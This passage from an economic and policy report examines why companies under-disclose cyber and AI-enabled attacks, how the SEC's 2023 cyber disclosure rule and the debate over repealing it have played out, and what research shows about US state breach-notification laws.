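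A subsidy can sort companies by their disclosure costs without anyone having to check those costs. If the government pays 5 for each disclosure, a company gets 7 in all, which is enough for those whose costs are 6 but not for those whose costs are 18. If it pays only 3, nobody discloses. Admati and Pfleiderer concluded that neither subsidies nor minimum requirements are better in every case. In a summary of the research by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Pfleiderer explains the shortage of information by saying that "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else". He and Admati nevertheless thought it unlikely that one uniform rule would suit all industries or countries, and it could even be worse than no rule.

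Disclosure can also harm other companies, in which case the market may produce too much of it. In a 1989 model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, which Smith also covers, investors can study only so many firms, so a firm that publishes better information draws attention away from its rivals. A rule requiring every company to publish a long statement about AI might have a similar effect if readers had less time for the few that contained useful information.

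### Free-riding on warnings about attacks

Companies that have been attacked have more practical information, such as how the intruder got in. Since the late 1990s, US governments have encouraged them to share it through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) asked in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* whether companies would do so voluntarily.

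In their model, a firm's security spending also protects another firm to the extent that the first shares what it learns. Suppose two identical firms would each spend 10 on security if they worked alone, and each now shares half of what it learns. In the simplest version of the model, a lesson from the other firm protects as well as one's own. Each firm then spends 6.67, and the other's lessons protect it as much as spending another 3.33 would. Both are as safe as before at two thirds of the cost.

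If the first firm stops sharing, its partner has to spend the full 10 again, and half of that still reaches the first firm. The first firm then needs to spend only 5 itself, which saves it 1.67. Sharing would have cost it nothing directly, but it would have let the partner spend less and so left the partner with less to pass on. The partner now gains nothing by sharing and has no reason to continue. When it stops, both firms are back to spending 10. Gordon and colleagues concluded that, without some added incentive, the firms end up sharing nothing.

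They also found that sharing always lowers a firm's total costs but doesn't always make it safer. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm saves more than the extra risk costs it, but customers whose data it holds are worse off unless it compensates them.

One proposed incentive is to charge each member of a sharing body for the losses the other members suffer, and to pay it a fixed sum in return. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the resulting losses. This works in theory, but the sharing body would have to know what every breach cost and how each firm's spending affects its risk, and companies are reluctant to reveal even that a breach has happened. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said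 their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC).

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a less pessimistic result by adding customers to the model. Customers feel safer buying from a firm whose rivals share what they know with it, so demand rises. But shared information may also leak and scare customers away. In January 2003, for instance, the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, accusing it of passing the company's information to potential competitors.

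When sharing information raises demand enough, firms share some, and those that share more also invest more in security. If rivals' sharing reduced demand, no firm would share. Firms share most in industries where products are close substitutes, because reassuring customers eases the pressure to cut prices. Larger firms share more than small ones. But firms acting alone share less than they would if they jointly maximised the industry's profits, and even that would be less than is best for society, because the firms don't count the benefit to their customers.

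The two models suit different companies. A firm that sells security software can expect its buyers to care about whom it shares information with. Few farmers choose a tractor for that reason, so a company like Deere is closer to the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model. For most victims of AI-enabled attacks, the benefit of a warning would go to others.

### One flaw, a thousand users

When AI agents exploit a flaw in software that many companies use, a warning can benefit other companies far more than in the ten-company example, but only if it comes quickly. Suppose that 1,000 companies run the same program and one of them discovers an intruder using an unknown flaw in it. Each company warned in time can switch the program off and save 1. If the attackers' agents break into another 100 companies every hour, a warning sent at once would save nearly 1,000, one sent after five hours about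 500, and one sent after ten hours nothing. If a human crew broke into ten companies a day instead, a warning sent after ten days would still save about 900.

The company that makes the discovery gains nothing from disclosing it, because the intruder is already inside its network. Disclosure would cost it 6, so it stays silent, as does every later victim. An annual report would be useless here, as would any rule that gave the company several days to decide. A public announcement can also do harm by telling other attackers about the flaw before a fix exists. Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws began before the fixes came out, so a prompt warning from an early target could have helped other users a great deal.

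Supply contracts are the private channel best suited to sharing information about exposure to AI-enabled threats, because some require suppliers to tell customers quickly about even a possible breach. In November 2026 the lawyer Hengesbaugh suggested that customers reconsider whether they want these terms. He proposed that suppliers instead give notice once they have reason to believe that the customer's data is affected or that a weakness could reach the customer's network.

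His reasons come from the autumn's attacks, when defenders were already stretched thin and many alarms proved false. A criminal may send a company an extortion note and list it on a leak site, but the sample of stolen data turns out to belong to someone else. Other samples look right at first, but their format matches nothing the company uses and they appear to be AI-generated. A customer that receives every such alarm from every supplier may miss a real one.

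This is sensible advice for a single customer, and it still covers the most urgent case, a weakness that could spread to the customer's own network. But it moves a judgement from the customer to the supplier, which has the usual reasons to delay bad news. "Reason to believe" can take days to establish, whereas a customer can disconnect a supplier on suspicion alone. The customer also considers only its own interests when it signs. It bears the whole burden of a false alarm, but much of the benefit of an early warning might go to companies it would have warned in turn.

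### A rule that changed conduct

Even if companies disclose too little, a mandate is useful only if someone acts on the information. The best evidence here that people do comes from mining. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which indicates a particularly serious breach of safety.

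All of this was already public on the website of the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could therefore test what difference it makes to put known facts in front of investors. They compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners didn't have to file. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* gives the sizes of the effects:

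- Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines.
- Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that owners paid for safety with slower work.
- The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative when a safety citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website.
- After an imminent danger order, mutual funds' ownership of the company fell more than twice as much if the company had filed an 8-K.

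A company could lower its injury count by recording fewer injuries, but government inspectors write the citations, so the fall in both suggests that safety improved. The cause is less certain. Christensen and colleagues describe greater awareness of safety issues as a "likely explanation", based on how share prices and funds reacted. The mines in the comparison group also had different kinds of owners, who may have faced other pressures in those years.

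The result applies only partly to AI-enabled threats. Inspectors had already collected the facts that mine owners had to disclose, and a count of citations leaves no room for boilerplate. A company that must describe its exposure has to produce the information itself, and may choose not to investigate thoroughly. To get a similar effect, a regulator would need to require a measure about as easy to count as citations, such as the number of days a company takes to repair flaws it knows about.

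## What has the SEC's cyber disclosure rule achieved?

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks within days and to describe every year how they manage cyber risk. Among US securities rules, it comes closest to requiring companies to disclose their exposure to AI-enabled threats. The SEC (2023) acted because, even after its guidance of 2011 and 2018, companies disclosed too little and in forms that investors found hard to compare. Companies that revealed a material attack usually did so in the annual report, which could be many months later. The SEC also noted that people with no programming skill could use AI to write attack code, but it wrote no separate terms for AI, so an attack by AI agents falls under the same rule as any other.

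### From detection to disclosure

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K governs incidents. It works in four steps:

1. The company discovers an incident, which the rule defines as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information systems or the information in them. No filing deadline runs yet.
2. The company decides, without unreasonable delay, whether the incident is material.
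3. If it is, the company files within four business days of that decision. It describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the impact the incident has had or is likely to have.
4. The company amends the filing once it learns any required facts that it didn't have at first.

A company that finds an intruder on Monday 5 October and decides on Friday 16 October that the incident is material has to disclose it by Thursday 22 October, 17 days after the discovery. That is quick compared with an annual report, but far too slow to warn other companies about an intruder who can take control of a network in three hours.

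The SEC had first proposed to require more, including the date of discovery, whether the intruder had stolen data and whether the company had repaired the damage. It narrowed the list after receiving more than 150 comment letters, some of which warned that such detail would help attackers. It also did not adopt a suggestion from its own Investor Advisory Committee that companies disclose the main factors behind their materiality decisions. Outsiders therefore learn of a decision only when the company judges an incident material, and even then they may not learn how it reached that judgment.

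The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, according to *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which expects delays only in exceptional cases. A second can add another 30 days. In extraordinary circumstances, a final delay on national security grounds can add up to 60 more, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*.

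Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which deals with exposure, requires a company to describe in each annual report its processes, "if any", for assessing and managing material cyber risks, and to state whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. The company must also describe how the board oversees those risks and what part management plays. Because these requirements concern procedure, a company can meet them fully without revealing how well its procedures work. It doesn't have to disclose how long it takes to repair a known flaw, or whether one employee can release a large payment alone.

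Companies' disclosures under Item 106 have come to look alike. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (April 2026), five banking and securities associations told the SEC that companies now describe similar frameworks, committees and reporting lines. They think this is partly because companies have copied their peers and partly because they have adopted processes to suit the rule. The associations want the SEC to repeal Item 106, so they have a reason to find it useless. But companies' risk factors became boilerplate in much the same way after the 2011 guidance.

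### How many companies have filed

The most complete count comes from *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to label the events in 292,984 Forms 8-K from January 2022 to June 2026, whatever item the company had filed them under. The model labelled 309 filings as cybersecurity incidents, of which 48 used Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect in December 2023, companies have filed about two thirds of these reports under other items, mostly Item 8.01, "Other Events", a voluntary item for news that no other item covers.

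These figures suggest that the rule did little to increase the number of incidents that companies announce. If 48 filings are a third of the total since December 2023, companies filed about 145 reports in the 30 months after the rule took effect and about 165 in the two years before, a fall from about seven a month to five. The estimate is rough because about a quarter of the model's labels were wrong across all types of event. Serious attacks may also have been rarer in the later period. Still, if the rule had forced many companies to disclose material attacks they would otherwise have hidden, the count should have risen.

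If 5,000 US-listed companies had faced the same yearly ransomware risk as large Dutch businesses, estimated at about 1.3%, they would have suffered about 160 attacks in those 30 months, more than three times the number of Item 1.05 filings. That gap doesn't prove concealment, because many of the attacks would have been immaterial and companies would have announced others under Item 8.01. The number of filings also depends heavily on each company's own view of what is material.

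### The guidance of May 2024

At first, some companies used Item 1.05 for attacks they had not yet judged material, or stated in the same filing that they expected no material effect. The banks say these companies wanted to avoid second-guessing by the SEC. On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, discouraged the practice in a statement quoted in Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). He wanted companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and announce the others under Item 8.01.

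Companies followed his advice. According to SIFMA, they made fewer than half as many Item 1.05 filings in 2025 as in 2024, and they have made about 50 cyber filings under Item 8.01 since the statement. The remaining Item 1.05 filings are more informative. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that no company specified a material impact on its finances or operations before April 2024, whereas six of 15 did afterwards. The other nine still did not, although the impact is what shareholders most need to know.

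Two cases from 2026 show the range of practice. The drug maker Amgen decided on 29 July that a theft of company and patient data from cloud storage was material, because of the volume and possible sensitivity of the files. It filed under Item 1.05 two days later, according to *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, a page from a vendor of filing data. In June, River Financial Corporation filed under Item 1.05 and then amended its report three times in five weeks. Amendments like these let a company file early, before it has all the facts.

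On 11 March, the medical equipment maker Stryker announced an incident under Item 8.01 and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether a material impact was likely. The next day it described the disruption to its operations under Item 7.01, which covers news that a company wants all investors to receive at once. It never filed under Item 1.05, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the same vendor. Investors heard about the attack promptly, so the public lost little. But the four-day deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident is material, so it never applies to a company that doesn't make that decision.

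Investors who search only for Item 1.05 will therefore miss most announced incidents. Incidents are hard to find under Item 8.01 because companies also use it to report dividends, completed mergers and drug trial results. Dolphin and colleagues needed a language model to separate these kinds of news.

### How share prices react

If a filing tells investors something new and bad, the share price should fall. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined all 54 Item 1.05 reports up to 12 November 2025, from 36 companies. Between the day before the filing and five trading days after it, shares fell by 3.07% on average. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%. Technology companies fared about the same as the others.

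The overall fall is probably real, but the contrast between small and large companies is less reliable. Block sorted companies by their market value at the time of his study rather than before the attack, so a company whose shares fell sharply after an attack was more likely to count as small, which would widen the gap. He also didn't subtract overall market movements. And he treated every report as a separate incident, although 15 of the companies filed two or three and the rule requires amendments, so some of the reports are probably updates on earlier incidents. That may be why his total is higher than the 48 that Dolphin and colleagues counted, even though their data run seven months longer.

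Other research doesn't settle the matter. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) describes the earlier share-price studies as conflicting, with some finding small falls, some no effect and some rises. *Discerning Cyber Risk* (Clare and Coggeshall, 2026) concludes that the harm to shareholders lasts, though Clare runs a business that sells cyber-risk services.

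None of these studies can isolate the rule's effect. The mining study could compare owners that had to file with owners that didn't, but the SEC applied the cyber rule to almost all listed companies at nearly the same time. The counts also stop before Black October, so they don't show how companies behaved when attacks came in a wave.

### SolarWinds and the retreat from enforcement

A company tempted to stay silent will consider what has happened to others that did. The SEC's best-known attempt to punish poor cyber disclosure was its case against the software company SolarWinds. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, which thousands of companies and government agencies used. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had exaggerated the company's defences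 before the attack and played down the attack afterwards.

In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about what the company had told investors after the attack. He let the SEC pursue a claim about a statement on the company's website about its security practices. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the case again, as Vaquill AI's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Update* (2026) reports.

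In October 2024, while the case was still running, the SEC settled with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast for roughly $7 million in total. All four had been affected by the SolarWinds attack, and the SEC accused them of misleading investors about it. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected that the SEC should treat such companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one".

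Penalties of this size wouldn't deter much concealment. The four companies paid less than $2 million each on average. If news of an attack cut the value of a $1 billion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $10 million. The SEC also has to discover the concealment before it can fine anyone. Private lawsuits may be the greater threat, but they too depend on the attack becoming public.

All of these cases concerned conduct from before the 2023 rule, so none tested Item 1.05. According to Vaquill AI, the SEC's published results for its 2025 financial year listed no new cyber-disclosure cases. It concludes that enforcement has narrowed to false statements made to investors. This gives companies an incentive to say little, since they risk having to defend any specific claim they make about their security but have little to fear from the SEC if they judge an attack immaterial and don't disclose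 it.

Earlier cases had a wider scope. In 2024 the printing and communications company R.R. Donnelley paid $2.1 million over a 2021 attack. According to Compliance Hub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*, the SEC alleged, among other things, that the company had not told the outside firm monitoring its systems how to escalate alerts. The case addressed the problem of managers not hearing about attacks that security staff know about. Without such cases, companies have less reason to make sure that news of an attack reaches the people who decide whether it is material.

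### The banks' case for repeal

On 22 May 2025, five associations, including the American Bankers Association and SIFMA, which represents securities firms, petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies (*Joint Petition for Rulemaking*). DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) notes that the associations' concerns match those of Peirce and Uyeda. In their April 2026 letter, the associations repeated the request and also asked the SEC to repeal Item 106.

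#### Help to attackers

After the SEC proposed the rule in March 2022, commenters objected that a public filing made during an attack would tip off the intruder and could draw other attackers to the same flaw, particularly in a supplier's product that many companies use.

The worry about tipping off the intruder is reasonable for espionage, where defenders may want to watch an intruder without his knowing. It is weaker for ransomware, because the gang has already announced itself. Whether a filing helps other attackers depends on what it contains, and the rule doesn't require a company to publish technical details of the flaw or its response. A sentence such as "an intruder took files from our cloud storage" would give a hacker very little help. The banks' letter gives no example of a filing that led to a second attack.

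The banks make a similar complaint about Item 106. Many companies name the roles of the officers who manage cyber risk, which the banks say helps criminals impersonate those officers. AI strengthens this argument, because a fraudster with a voice-cloning program would find that information useful. But anyone can usually find a company's senior officers on its own website, so the annual report gives criminals little new information.

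#### Conflict with confidential reporting

Financial institutions face at least ten confidential federal schemes for reporting cyber incidents, according to SIFMA. Congress has also passed an act that will require companies in critical industries to report incidents to CISA in confidence. The banks argue that public disclosure gives agencies less time to study an attack and warn other companies before the attackers realise what the authorities know.

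This is their strongest point when a flaw is shared and no fix exists, as with PHP2Shell. But it concerns timing, and a delay that was longer or easier to obtain would address it without repeal. The present delay is hard to use because the victim has to give the FBI or another agency detailed information while it is still working out what happened, and the Justice Department has to decide within the same four business days. The banks point out that most state breach laws make it easier for the police to request a delay.

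In 2023, the SEC considered the overlap with confidential reporting to CISA and adopted the rule anyway, because those reports don't reach investors. That reasoning still holds, however useful the reports are to other companies.

#### Extortion

The banks also argue that criminals exploit the rule by threatening to report victims to the SEC unless they pay. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, posted a screenshot of a complaint it had filed with the SEC against MeridianLink, which supplies software to lenders. The gang accused the company of failing to disclose the attack within four business days.

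The complaint had no legal force. Companies didn't have to comply with Item 1.05 until the following month, and the gang had counted the four days from the break-in, but the deadline runs from the company's decision that an incident is material. The gang also made the attack public, so it could no longer use its main threat, which was to reveal it.

The rule can give an extortionist more leverage, but mainly against companies that break it. If news of a material attack would cost a company $8 million, then without the rule the company might pay up to $8 million for silence. With the rule, a company that obeys the law must disclose the attack whether or not it pays, so silence is worth nothing to it. A company prepared to hide the attack illegally also risks penalties if it is exposed. If it expects those to add $2 million to the $8 million loss, the extortionist can demand up to $10 million.

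Some companies fall in between because they honestly haven't decided whether an attack is material. A complaint to the SEC could rush them into a decision or a payment, and the banks are right that a victim shouldn't have to deal with one during an attack. Gangs can also charge for unlocking files or for a promise to delete stolen data, and the rule doesn't affect either.

#### Whether companies would speak anyway

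The banks also object that early statements can be wrong. Because a company formally files an Item 1.05 report, it can face liability for errors under several provisions of securities law. Plaintiffs may quote the report, and an insurer may cite it to refuse a claim. If the SEC keeps the rule, the banks want the agency to confirm that companies' forecasts about an incident have the same protection from lawsuits as other forward-looking statements. This would remove a risk of early disclosure with little harm to investors, provided that it didn't cover statements a company knew to be false.

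The shift from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 is weak evidence for the banks' view that the older framework is enough, because the SEC itself told companies to use Item 8.01 for immaterial incidents. A company that voluntarily announces a minor attack might still hide a serious one. The estimate that companies filed at least as many incident reports before the rule supports the banks better. The evidence against them comes from a study of 2010–2015, which found that the attacks US companies withheld hurt their share prices more than the ones they disclosed. Nobody has repeated that study for the years since the rule, so neither side can yet show what repeal would change.

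### Where materiality fails

Both sides accept materiality as the test, but it suits a single large attack on one company better than cheap, automated attacks on many companies at once.

Suppose AI agents exploit the same flaw at 400 listed companies, each worth $2 billion, and each company loses $5 million. Each can reasonably judge its loss immaterial, because it is 0.25% of the company's value, so none files a disclosure. Together they have lost $2 billion. A pension fund that owns 1% of every company has lost $20 million, but none of the companies has to tell investors about the attack.

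Even when some victims file, outsiders learn only part of what happened. The SEC recognised this when it adopted the rule. Stinson's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* notes that one incident affecting several companies may be reportable for some and not for others, and may become reportable at different times. After an attack on a shared supplier, the worst-affected customers might file over several weeks, each describing its own loss, and none would have to estimate how many others were hit.

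The same problem arises within one company over time. The SEC proposed that companies add up immaterial incidents and disclose them if they were material together, but its final rule combines occurrences only if they form "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". If a company regards $15 million as material and five unrelated fraudsters each trick it out of $4 million, it may have nothing to file under Item 1.05, although it has lost $20 million. The loss will eventually appear in its accounts, but perhaps only as part of a larger figure. The banks want to remove even the series wording, because they find it unclear how similar or how close together the occurrences must be.

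Item 1.05 may not cover deepfake fraud. The rule applies to unauthorised occurrences that jeopardise a company's information systems or the information in them. When an employee believes a fake video of the finance director and makes a payment through the normal system, nobody has broken in, and the system has worked as designed. A lawyer could argue either way, so the company could plausibly claim that the four-day deadline didn't apply, though it would still have to account for a ruinous loss elsewhere in its filings.

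#### A bar that rises with the threat

Materiality also depends on what investors already expect. In November 2026, after the wave of attacks, Hengesbaugh advised companies to consider the surge, particularly in their own industry, when deciding whether they had to file. His argument has some logic, because US courts treat a fact as material if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information investors have, and an attack alters the mix less if investors expected one.

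Suppose an attack costs a company 4% of its value. If investors expect one company in ten to be hit this year, the share price already allows for a loss of 0.4%, and news of an attack lowers it by the other 3.6%. If they expect half of all companies to be hit, the price already allows for 2%, so the news lowers it by only 2%, even though the attack does the same damage.

The argument has limits. Investors who expect half of all companies to be hit still need disclosure to find out which half. An attack also changes what they expect next, since a company that has been hit twice in a year probably has weaker defences than one that hasn't been hit. And courts have told companies to resolve doubts about materiality in investors' favour. Hengesbaugh himself suggests weighing all the relevant factors, including the size of the loss.

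If companies widely adopt his reasoning, filings could become a misleading measure of the threat. Suppose listed companies suffer 200 attacks in a year and judge 20% of them material, which makes 40 filings. The next year they suffer 600 attacks but judge only 5% of them material, which makes 30. Filings would have fallen by a quarter even though attacks had tripled.

### The SEC's position on AI

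In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how the board oversees it and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Chairman Paul Atkins told the committee at its 4 December meeting that existing rules already capture material information, so the SEC shouldn't prescribe disclosure topic by topic. The recommendation concerned a company's own use of AI, so even if the SEC had accepted it, companies would have had to disclose little more about criminals who use AI against them.

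The banks cited his reply in arguing against the cyber rule, saying that if AI needs no special disclosure, neither does cybersecurity. The two positions are consistent, but companies write boilerplate about AI under the general duty to describe material risks, and without the rule their cyber disclosures could become boilerplate too.

Under Atkins, the SEC has been cutting rules generally. In 2025 it withdrew proposed cybersecurity rules for investment firms, including one that would have required them to notify the SEC immediately of significant incidents, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Cyber-Related Rule Applicable to Broker-Dealers*. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was returning to its roots of promoting innovation. In January 2026 Atkins asked for public comments on reforming all of Regulation S-K, which he said buries investors in immaterial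 information. The SEC had planned to propose a broad overhaul of company disclosure in April 2026, though Thomson Reuters' *Disclosure Rationalization Project Likely Means Major Overhaul of SEC Rules* warned that the 2025 government shutdown might delay it.

The cyber rule has survived so far. In November 2026 Hengesbaugh was still advising clients on the four-day deadline. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed that month, would simplify what companies disclose about executive pay. It would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 106, which covers cybersecurity. Unless the SEC acts quickly, companies will answer the same questions about procedure for 2026 that they answered before Black October.

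## What have breach-notification laws achieved?

Breach-notification laws protect the people whose data a company holds, whereas the SEC's rule protects investors and leaves out any attack too small to matter to them. If thieves take the card numbers of 2,000 customers from a retailer worth $10 billion, the loss is immaterial to shareholders, but the retailer must still notify the customers. The laws also apply to unlisted companies, so they cover many incidents that securities law misses. Because US states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had one with states that didn't yet, which the SEC's rule doesn't allow.

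### Trigger, recipients and clock

California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect the next year. By 2018 every other state and the District of Columbia had one. A typical law applies when someone without authority acquires computerised personal information, which the early laws generally defined as a person's name together with another identifier, such as a driver's licence, passport or credit card number. The company must then notify the residents affected. The law that applies depends on where the customer lives, so a shop in Oregon that loses Californians' data has to follow California's law. Most of the laws exempt encrypted data.

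*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) reports that 33 of the 51 laws apply when an intruder has acquired the data, 14 when an intruder has merely gained access to it, and four only when misuse has happened or is likely. Thirty exempt breaches that do not harm residents. Some states also require notice to the attorney general or to credit reporting agencies. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) notes that the usual deadline is "without unreasonable delay", and that states with a fixed limit mostly allow 45, 60 or 90 days.

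The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets a much shorter deadline. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and counts losing or destroying that data as a breach, as well as leaking it. Article 33 requires a company to report a breach to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, the company must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high. Because this threshold is higher, the authority hears about many breaches that the people affected never learn of.

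Legislators expected breach-notification laws to reduce harm in two ways. People who learn that a thief has their details can close accounts or freeze their credit reports, which stops anyone from opening new accounts in their names. Companies might also protect data better to avoid having to notify people of a breach.

### Did identity theft fall?

After Colorado adopted its breach-notification law, identity-theft reports there fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007. In New Mexico, which had no such law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have had the same increase as New Mexico, the law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 reports per 100,000 people. Kesari uses this comparison as a simple illustration of how to estimate a law's effect. The estimate is weak because Colorado might not have followed New Mexico's trend.

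Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, covering all 50 states, 45 of which had adopted a law by the end of 2009. They compared identity theft in each state before and after its law, and with other states in the same half-year, adjusting for income, unemployment and reports of other kinds of fraud.

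This result would be misleading if states passed laws because identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this in an earlier draft, which put the reduction at 5.7%, and found no sign that states with more identity theft had acted sooner. Chance also plays a part in whether laws pass. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

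The 6.1% reduction is in all reported identity theft, but company breaches caused at most 35% of the known cases. If the laws affected only those cases, they prevented about one in six of them. The draft estimates that the laws saved $87 million a year, with a margin of error from $25 million to $150 million, which is small compared with yearly identity theft losses in the tens of billions.

The benefit may not have lasted. Romanosky and colleagues found some reduction in identity theft about a year after a law took effect, but no clear reduction at 18 months. They suspect that people stopped paying attention to breach letters. When the data broker ChoicePoint lost the records of 163,000 people, fewer than 10% took up its offer of free credit monitoring. In an FTC survey, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach letters.

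Vaaler and Greenwood also found a significant drop in identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but it disappears over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records lost, whatever type of law a state had.

Breach figures are hard to interpret because notification laws also increase the share of breaches that companies announce. If companies suffer 100 breaches a year and announce half of them, the public count is 50. If a law then cuts breaches to 70 and makes companies announce 80% of them, the count rises to 56, although breaches have fallen by 30%. Identity-theft reports don't depend on what companies announce, so the lack of any lasting fall in those reports is stronger evidence against the laws.

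The method can also miss benefits that cross state borders. Once a national chain had to notify its Californian customers of a breach, it may have notified customers everywhere and improved its security in every state. It would then have had nothing left to change when another state passed a law five years later. Comparing states measures the effect of one more law, which could be close to zero even if the first few laws had large effects.

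Kesari asked which parts of the laws matter. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier trend in identity-theft reports, and measured how far the two diverged after adoption. His data run to 2020.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notice to the people affected (the basic law) | −5.6% |
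| Notice to the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed time limit | −9.3% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data along with the key | −11.5% |
| A right for individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Telling a regulator seems to do more good than telling the public alone. Kesari can't show why, but a regulator has more expertise than the average consumer and can investigate. However, if a state adopted several provisions in one bill, the method could attribute their combined effect to each one.

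Some of the other rows are uncertain. Before adoption, the mixes for the time limit matched the real states much less closely than those for any other provision, so the 9.3% figure is less reliable. An earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, which used a different method and data up to 2015, also found benefits from notifying regulators and credit agencies. But it found that time limits, encryption rules and low-risk exemptions each had the opposite effect to the one Kesari reports.

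Kesari found less identity theft where companies can skip notification if they judge a breach harmless. If companies were abusing this exemption, one would expect more. Perhaps people who receive fewer letters take each one more seriously. Extra letters may also have made people more likely to report thefts without changing how many occurred, though Kesari sees little evidence for that.

### Letters, investors and other bad news

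Notification laws can make companies improve security only if sending notification letters harms them. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the need to protect reputation and sales as the main way the laws are supposed to work. The evidence that the letters do much damage is thin. In early 2007, the retailer behind T.J. Maxx disclosed a breach that involved more than 47 million customer records. It reported costs of $178 million from the breach, but a year later its quarterly profit was up by 47%.

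Companies can also offset the fall in share price after a breach disclosure by releasing good news on the same day. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures* reports that share prices fell by only 0.27% on average after disclosures between 2005 and 2014, and that each extra piece of good news released that day could add 0.47%. If the law gives companies weeks to disclose a breach, they have plenty of time to arrange this, or to wait for the kind of busy news day studied in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*.

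Yet companies did respond to the laws. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that after a law passed, companies were more likely to increase their cybersecurity spending and to have a cybersecurity officer. The cost of equity, the return shareholders demand for bearing a company's risk, fell on average. It fell less for companies that had already been managing their cybersecurity risk, as expected if the laws worked by getting the others to act. Share prices also rose on key dates in the laws' passage, so investors apparently expected to gain from them, even if managers saw them as a burden.

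This is hard to reconcile with Vaaler and Greenwood's finding that breaches didn't fall. Attackers may have improved as fast as defenders did, or firms may have spent the extra money on measures that do more to reassure investors than to stop intruders. The problem with counting breaches could also hide a real improvement.

Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that the risk of a stock-price crash rose after states adopted the laws. Such a crash typically happens when managers have held back several pieces of bad news that then come out together. Obaydin and colleagues think that managers fear investors will overreact to a breach they have to announce, and so withhold other bad news, which leaves shareholders better informed about breaches but less informed about other problems. For example, a manager who must announce a stolen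 customer database in March might keep quiet until autumn about a large contract the company is losing.

A lower cost of equity can occur alongside a higher crash risk, because the cost of equity is the return investors require, while crash risk is the risk of rare, sudden falls in the share price. If managers conceal other bad news well, investors won't demand a higher return to compensate for it until it comes out.

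### A clock that the company starts

Lin and She, of the University of Hong Kong, studied whether companies subject to state notification laws tell the truth about when they discover an attack. Their work doesn't cover the SEC's rule, although its summary mentions the rule as part of the same trend toward faster disclosure.

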